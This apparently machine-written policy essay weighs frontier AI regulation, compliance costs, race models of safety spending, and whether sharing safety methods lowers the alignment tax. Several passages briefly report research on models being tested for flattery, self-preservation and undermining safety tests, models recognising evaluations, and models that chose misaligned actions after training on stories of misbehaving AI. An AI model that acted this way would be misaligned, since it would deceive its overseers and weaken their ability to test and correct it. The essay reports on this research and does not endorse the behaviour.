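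OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the idea builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on November 22. Pachocki acknowledges that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. A regulator would need to specify which text to test models on and how to calculate the result. It would also need other tests, since later training can make a model better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text.

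The two companies differ most on enforcement. Amodei wants Congress to give an agency the power to stop a model. UA.News notes that OpenAI's statement doesn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Unless OpenAI settles these points, its standards would have the same weakness as the accord.

### Small firms and the charge of regulatory capture

A rule that is cheap for a large company can ruin a small one. Suppose compliance takes a staff of ten and costs $5 million a year. That is less than 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $67 billion, but 25 percent for a start-up that takes in $20 million.

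Published estimates of compliance costs suggest that the same standard can burden small companies more than large ones, but they were not made for frontier developers. In 2021 the European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that meeting the requirements for a typical high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, would cost €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4 percent of the system's price of about €170,000. A supporting study led by Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies estimated that a company with no quality-management system would pay another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. A large company can spread that cost over many products, while a small one may have only one. These figures don't cover delayed and withheld releases, which make up much of the cost of safety at the frontier.

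Legislators can exempt small developers. With California's revenue threshold of $500 million, a $5 million compliance bill would be at most 1 percent of revenue for a company subject to all the duties. OpenAI supported exemptions in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which opposed licences and audits for models below a significant level of capability. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded laboratory could train a very capable model before it had sold anything. It would then compete with fully regulated developers while exempt from most of the rules. Thresholds based on computing or tested capability avoid this problem, although distillation can sometimes keep a capable model under a computing threshold.

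A more serious charge is that large companies want rules to exclude competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. When Amodei published his June proposals, Axios expected new accusations that the company was trying to lock in its dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Leland's work gives some reason for suspicion, since he concluded that an industry that writes its own standards is more likely to set them too high than too low.

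A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. One of the company's leading lobbyists then promised to revise it, including its treatment of state laws, according to UA.News. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is regulatory capture. He says real capture happens over years and mostly out of sight, while AI companies are arguing for regulation openly, to a public that largely distrusts them.

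Publicity doesn't prove good motives, and a rule that benefits Anthropic could still be a good rule. Comparing which companies each proposal would burden is more useful than judging Anthropic's motives. Expensive licensing would favor the largest developers, because small companies would pay nearly as much as large ones. The waiting period would mainly hold back the company with the best model, and its competitors could use the time to catch up, so it would be an odd way for Anthropic to protect its position.

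### Developers abroad

A national law doesn't bind every rival, and in the race model this can make it harmful. Take the leader from before, with a domestic runner-up 0.2 behind, and add a foreign developer 0.4 behind that the law can't reach. With e = 1 for everyone, the results are:

| Domestic minimum | Who wins | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The leader | 0.2 | 80% |
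| 0.2 | The leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | The foreign developer | Just under 0.1 | Just over 90% |

With a minimum of 0.5, the leader scores 0.5 below its capability. The foreign developer starts 0.4 behind and can beat that score with safety just under 0.1. With a minimum of 0.2, the leader can stay ahead by keeping its safety below 0.4, even if the foreign developer takes no precautions. The country can therefore make its developers safer, but only if the minimum is smaller than its lead over the rivals it doesn't regulate.

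According to InfoCom, Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up. Amodei proposes slowing China at the same time. He would block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment, stop Chinese developers from renting American data centers remotely, and do more to prevent distillation and the theft of models and research secrets. In the example, if such measures widened the gap to 0.6, the leader could choose a safety level of up to 0.6 and stay ahead, so it could meet a minimum of 0.5.

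The actual American lead over China may be long enough for some of Amodei's rules. If Chinese developers did not slow down, the two-month delay that the AI Futures Project expects from the waiting period would use up roughly a quarter of the seven-to-nine-month lead that ChinaTalk estimates. The whole package of rules would use up more of it, and a rule that held back American developers for years would require an agreement with China or a much larger lead.

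Countries can also regulate foreign companies that want to sell to them, as the EU does. But a developer that leaves the European market escapes those rules and can keep building the same model elsewhere. In 2023 OpenAI proposed an international authority, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect and audit any project above a certain capability. Such an authority could inspect the foreign developer in the example if the developer's government allowed it.

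### Compliance on paper

Companies may satisfy the text of a law without becoming safer. Amodei used to worry about this. He writes that in 2023 and 2024, legislation was likely to create low-value requirements and miss the most important risks, because nobody yet knew what form those risks would take. He thinks that has changed now that models have shown serious cyber capabilities.

Mowshowitz still doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He thinks this shows that a company will submit one document for the law and use another for its real decisions. A more innocent explanation is that a company may hesitate to promise more than the law requires if a state can fine it for breaking the promise. In either case,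 the legal document may be weak evidence of how careful the company is.

The race model suggests that a minimum standard would still help if developers only partly complied, though less than intended. If every developer can meet a minimum of 0.5 on paper with real safety of only 0.25, the leader in the two-team example could sustain real safety of 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45. That is less than the intended 0.7 but more than the original 0.2. This assumes that the precautions on paper take almost no resources. If the paperwork takes researchers away from real safety work, real safety would be lower.

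Compliance with rules about observable actions is harder to fake than compliance with rules about good judgment. An inspector with access to a company's computing records could check whether it had used a new model for capability research during a waiting period, provided the line between capability and safety research was clear. Embedded evaluators could also compare a company's reports with what its staff do. Mowshowitz sees them as a possible partial answer to who decides what a risk report must contain and whether it is good enough. But an evaluator with no authority to act on a problem still relies on the company to fix it.

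### When a minimum becomes a maximum

Companies may treat the legal minimum as all they need to do. In the race model, the leader exceeds it by exactly the size of its lead, so closely matched developers would all settle at the minimum. The level of the standard therefore matters a great deal, and one that suits today's models could be far too low for later ones. Amodei's plan would let a regulator change the thresholds without a new law.

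Liability gives developers another reason to exceed the minimum. Amodei wants companies to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have followed every safety rule. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability isn't enough on its own.

A federal law could also become a legal maximum, by preventing states from passing stricter ones. Lotz reports that Amodei says a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". The policy framework that accompanied his June essay, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let Congress override state safety laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework, and only on the matters it covers. Mowshowitz would allow at most a very narrow override. A single national standard is simpler for developers, but if Congress set it too low, states could not raise it.

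Some legislators think even Amodei's minimum is much too low. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei opposes stopping development partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build such systems first. A ban would put every developer it covered in the same position, but it would give developers it didn't cover a larger advantage than any other rule would.

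## Does sharing safety methods lower the cost for everyone?

Sharing safety methods could lower the alignment tax, whereas a minimum standard makes every developer bear the tax without lowering it. A safety method usually takes far more work to find than to copy, so once one developer publishes it, the others can skip most of the research.

Suppose a method costs $100 million to find and $5 million to copy. Six developers that each found it alone would spend $600 million in total. If one found and published it and the other five copied it, the six would spend $125 million (100 + 5 × 5). The developer that found it would still spend $95 million more than each rival, so a company that cared only about its own position would rather copy a method than find one.

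In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argues that alignment shouldn't be a competition and that researchers should share their progress freely, because everyone benefits when AI is better aligned. Amodei's "race to the top" also relies partly on publication, since other companies can adopt safety techniques once they are public.

### What copying can save

Copying mainly reduces the development tax, because a developer can reuse research, software, tests and training data. It can also save time. OpenAI sped up its own alignment work partly by reusing data and code, and a rival with the same material could presumably have saved some time on its first attempt. But the rival would still have had to train and evaluate its own model, one step after another.

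Publishing a safety method doesn't eliminate the cost of running it. Other developers could copy the cheaper version of Anthropic's classifiers, but each would still have an overhead of about 1 percent on its own traffic. Publication also doesn't shorten a pause or bring in revenue from a withheld model. It reduces the performance tax only if the published method remedies lost capability or replaces a method that harms capability more.

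### Three cases from 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to test other models for behavior such as deception. The Decoder reports that Anthropic built it on Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, and tried it on 14 leading models. The institute used an early version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the announcement, *Petri*. In May 2026, Anthropic handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

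So a company and a government institute have each built on the other's work. Nobody appears to have measured how much labor this saved, and the institute does not compete with Anthropic. A better test would compare what a rival developer spends on an audit with and without Petri.

*Alignment Pretraining* allows a rough estimate of how much computing sharing can save. Its researchers released their models, data and tests, and they also used material that others had released. They took their ordinary baseline model from an earlier project, Deep Ignorance, instead of pretraining it themselves, though one of them had also worked on that project. A full training run takes about 20,000 chip-hours, and pretraining covers 500 billion of its 550 billion tokens (pieces of text). If computing is proportional to text, reusing the model saved them about 18,000 chip-hours.

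The same study illustrates why a developer can't always use shared material unchanged. The researchers fine-tuned their models on data from OLMo 3, an open model, whose safety examples were mostly about misuse. The model they had trained on stories of well-behaved AI became slightly more misaligned afterward. They attribute this to the mismatch between the two datasets. A company that adopted their method would probably have to write new documents, or at least adjust its later training. Companies seldom disclose what is in their training data, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any have adopted the method.

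In the third case, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's tests in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They looked for flattery, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine safety tests, with some outside safeguards switched off. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than OpenAI's o3 to help with misuse, including drug synthesis.

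The two companies shared results, so each benefited from tests it hadn't designed. That probably improved their safety work without making it cheaper, because each also had to spend time testing a competitor's models. The exchange didn't immediately become routine, and more than a year later the companies were still negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*.

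Companies also share information privately. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A warning about a new jailbreak can save other members from having to discover it themselves. But most of this information concerns misuse and security, and developers outside the forum don't receive it.

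The Information reports in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies plan to set up a safety standards body without government oversight, possibly by the end of 2026. If the body produced common tests, each developer would have fewer to write.

### When cheaper safety pays for more speed

Even if every developer adopts a cheaper method, the risk may not fall much. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a future in which a breakthrough makes alignment cheap, every company learns of it, and AI systems are just as risky several years later. The explanation is risk compensation, in which people take more risks once an activity becomes safer. Seat belts and bicycle helmets lose some of their benefit this way. Competition with rivals gives AI developers a further reason to take more risks.

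Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu and two co-authors model this as a tradeoff between safety and performance. In their model, a safety breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer, but it also lets a developer build a more powerful system at the old level of risk.

The related model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, shows how a saving on safety can turn into speed. In one version of it:

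safety = A × √(computing spent on safety) / performance

performance = √(computing spent on performance)

Suppose a developer uses 20 units of computing for safety research and 80 for performance, and a shared method then doubles the productivity of its safety research. If the developer changes nothing else, its odds of avoiding a disaster double. But it could instead do the old amount of safety work with 5 units and move the other 15 to performance, which would rise by 9 percent. Because a more powerful system is harder to make safe, the odds of avoiding a disaster would then be 8 percent lower than before the new method.

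Whether developers would spend the saving this way depends on what they gain from extra performance. Take two identical developers and some invented numbers:

- Each developer's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance.
- The winner's system causes a disaster with probability performance/300.
- Winning safely is worth 1, and losing or a disaster is worth 0.

When the two are level, a developer that raises its performance by 1 percent raises its chance of winning by about half a percent. It also lowers the chance that its system is safe by risk/(1 − risk) percent. It stops adding performance when the two effects are equal:

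risk / (1 − risk) = 1/2

risk = 1/3

Both developers therefore choose a performance of 100, and the risk is 33 percent. Now a breakthrough halves the risk at every level of performance, to performance/600. The equation is the same as before, so the developers want to double their performance to 200, which would return the risk to 33 percent. They can do so only if a performance of 200 is technically possible.

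| Highest performance possible | Performance before and after | Risk before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 200 or more | 100, then 200 | 33%, then 33% |
| 150 | 100, then 150 | 33%, then 25% |
| 100 | 100, then 100 | 33%, then 17% |

The breakthrough has its full effect when developers are already at the highest performance they can reach. Modeling Cooperation concludes, counterintuitively, that safety improvements may help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already going as fast as they can. Companies that have been holding back for safety's sake can still speed up, so in their case only a very large improvement is certain to reduce the risk.

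The total risk can also rise. In the example, suppose that the odds of winning depend on the absolute gap in performance, as the odds in a chess match depend on the gap in the players' ratings. If each unit of performance adds a risk of c, and one unit of lead multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.7, the same reasoning gives:

c / (1 − risk) = 1/2

risk = 1 − 2c

If the breakthrough reduces c from 40 to 20 percentage points, the risk rises from 20 to 60 percent, because each developer raises its performance from 0.5 to 3. Modeling Cooperation considers an increase in total risk highly unlikely in practice. Such an increase requires a particular rule for deciding who wins and a safety improvement that works at every level of performance.

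Partial compensation seems more plausible than either extreme. Performance always has some limit, but a safety breakthrough could move that limit by also helping researchers build more capable systems. The model also assumes that developers choose precautions by comparing their costs and benefits, but Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that they may not. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that financial incentives may lead reckless developers to reject even convincing safety research.

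Sharing works better with a legal minimum. In the first version of the example, a law limiting risk to 17 percent would have forced both developers to halve their performance before the breakthrough. Afterward, they could obey the same law at their original performance of 100. The law would then be much easier to accept, and it would still stop them from using the whole breakthrough to gain speed.

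### Methods that also advance capability

A developer that publishes an alignment method may also make its rivals' systems more capable. RLHF is the usual example, and critics argue that the money and attention it attracted hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) advises funders to be more reluctant to support research that does harm as well as good.

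Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, defended that work against critics in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought it had done little to speed up AI, because companies could have got nearly the same products by training models on good sample answers, and because someone else would have developed RLHF as it became more valuable. He also argued that if RLHF had been held back, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and the change would have been more abrupt when they caught up. But he didn't claim that every advance in RLHF is an advance in alignment.

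His comparison is with a model trained on sample answers, so InstructGPT's large advantage over the original GPT-3 doesn't refute him. His second argument applies to publication in general. If rivals would have found a method three months later anyway, publishing it speeds up that part of their work by at most three months. The argument is weaker for a method that few people are looking for.

The overlap also complicates rules that reserve computing for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that must fix the shares of computing before it knows how well safety research works. In the paper's tests, committing early does little harm unless safety work also advances capability. In that case, the computing reserved for safety may also speed up the development the regulator wants to slow.

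On the other hand, careless companies are more likely to adopt a safety method if it also improves their products. Developers could reasonably publish such a method when the safety gain is large and the capability gain is small or would soon have happened anyway.

### Trade secrets and competition law

A company has the most reason to keep secret the methods that rivals would most like to copy. A technique that makes a model both safer and more useful is a competitive advantage, and publishing even a technique with no commercial value may reveal how the company trains its models. Mowshowitz says intellectual property is one reason the companies have limited embedded evaluators' access.

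Companies can share some safety work without exposing those secrets. Petri tests a model from the outside, so anyone can use it without learning how Anthropic trains Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating an agreement under which each would test the other's models through the ordinary commercial interface and keep none of the data. That protects secrets, but the testers can't examine the training that produced a failure.

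Competition law may be another obstacle. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports lawyers' warnings that American authorities could treat coordination among leading AI companies as an illegal restriction of output. The warning applies most clearly to an agreement to slow down. A company that publishes a method for anyone to use isn't restricting output. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September 2026 that OpenAI's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no exemption from competition law.

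Two senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, have nonetheless proposed a narrow one. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that it would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract their data. It would therefore do more to help companies warn each other about dangers than to help them agree on pace, which Amodei thinks will need government support.

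Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, objects that the leading companies' calls for safety could help them keep their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else. His objection is more convincing against a standards body run by three large companies than against open publication. In the earlier example, a small company that couldn't afford $100 million of research might still afford the $5 million to copy the result.

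### Methods that publication can weaken

Some safety methods work less well once they are public. An attacker who knows exactly what a filter detects can try to evade the filter. Published tests can end up in the training data of later models, which may then learn to recognize them. Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri* explains that a researcher can't see how a model generally behaves if the model detects the evaluation.

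Developers can publish the software but keep some of the tests private, and they can replace tests that become less useful. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests harder to recognize, and a later add-on called Dish runs them with the instructions and software that a model would have in real use. Public tests take ongoing work because they have to be replaced. A rival's tests have an advantage because a developer can't train its model on questions it has never seen.

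Safety research can make models worse by entering their training data. *Alignment Pretraining* found that a model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI chose the misaligned action 51 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the base model. The increase appeared only on questions related to those documents, and after fine-tuning this model was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Removing most text about AI from the training data lowered the base model's rate from 45 to 31 percent, but adding documents about well-behaved AI worked much better. A developer worried about this effect could change its own training data, so researchers would not have to keep their findings secret.
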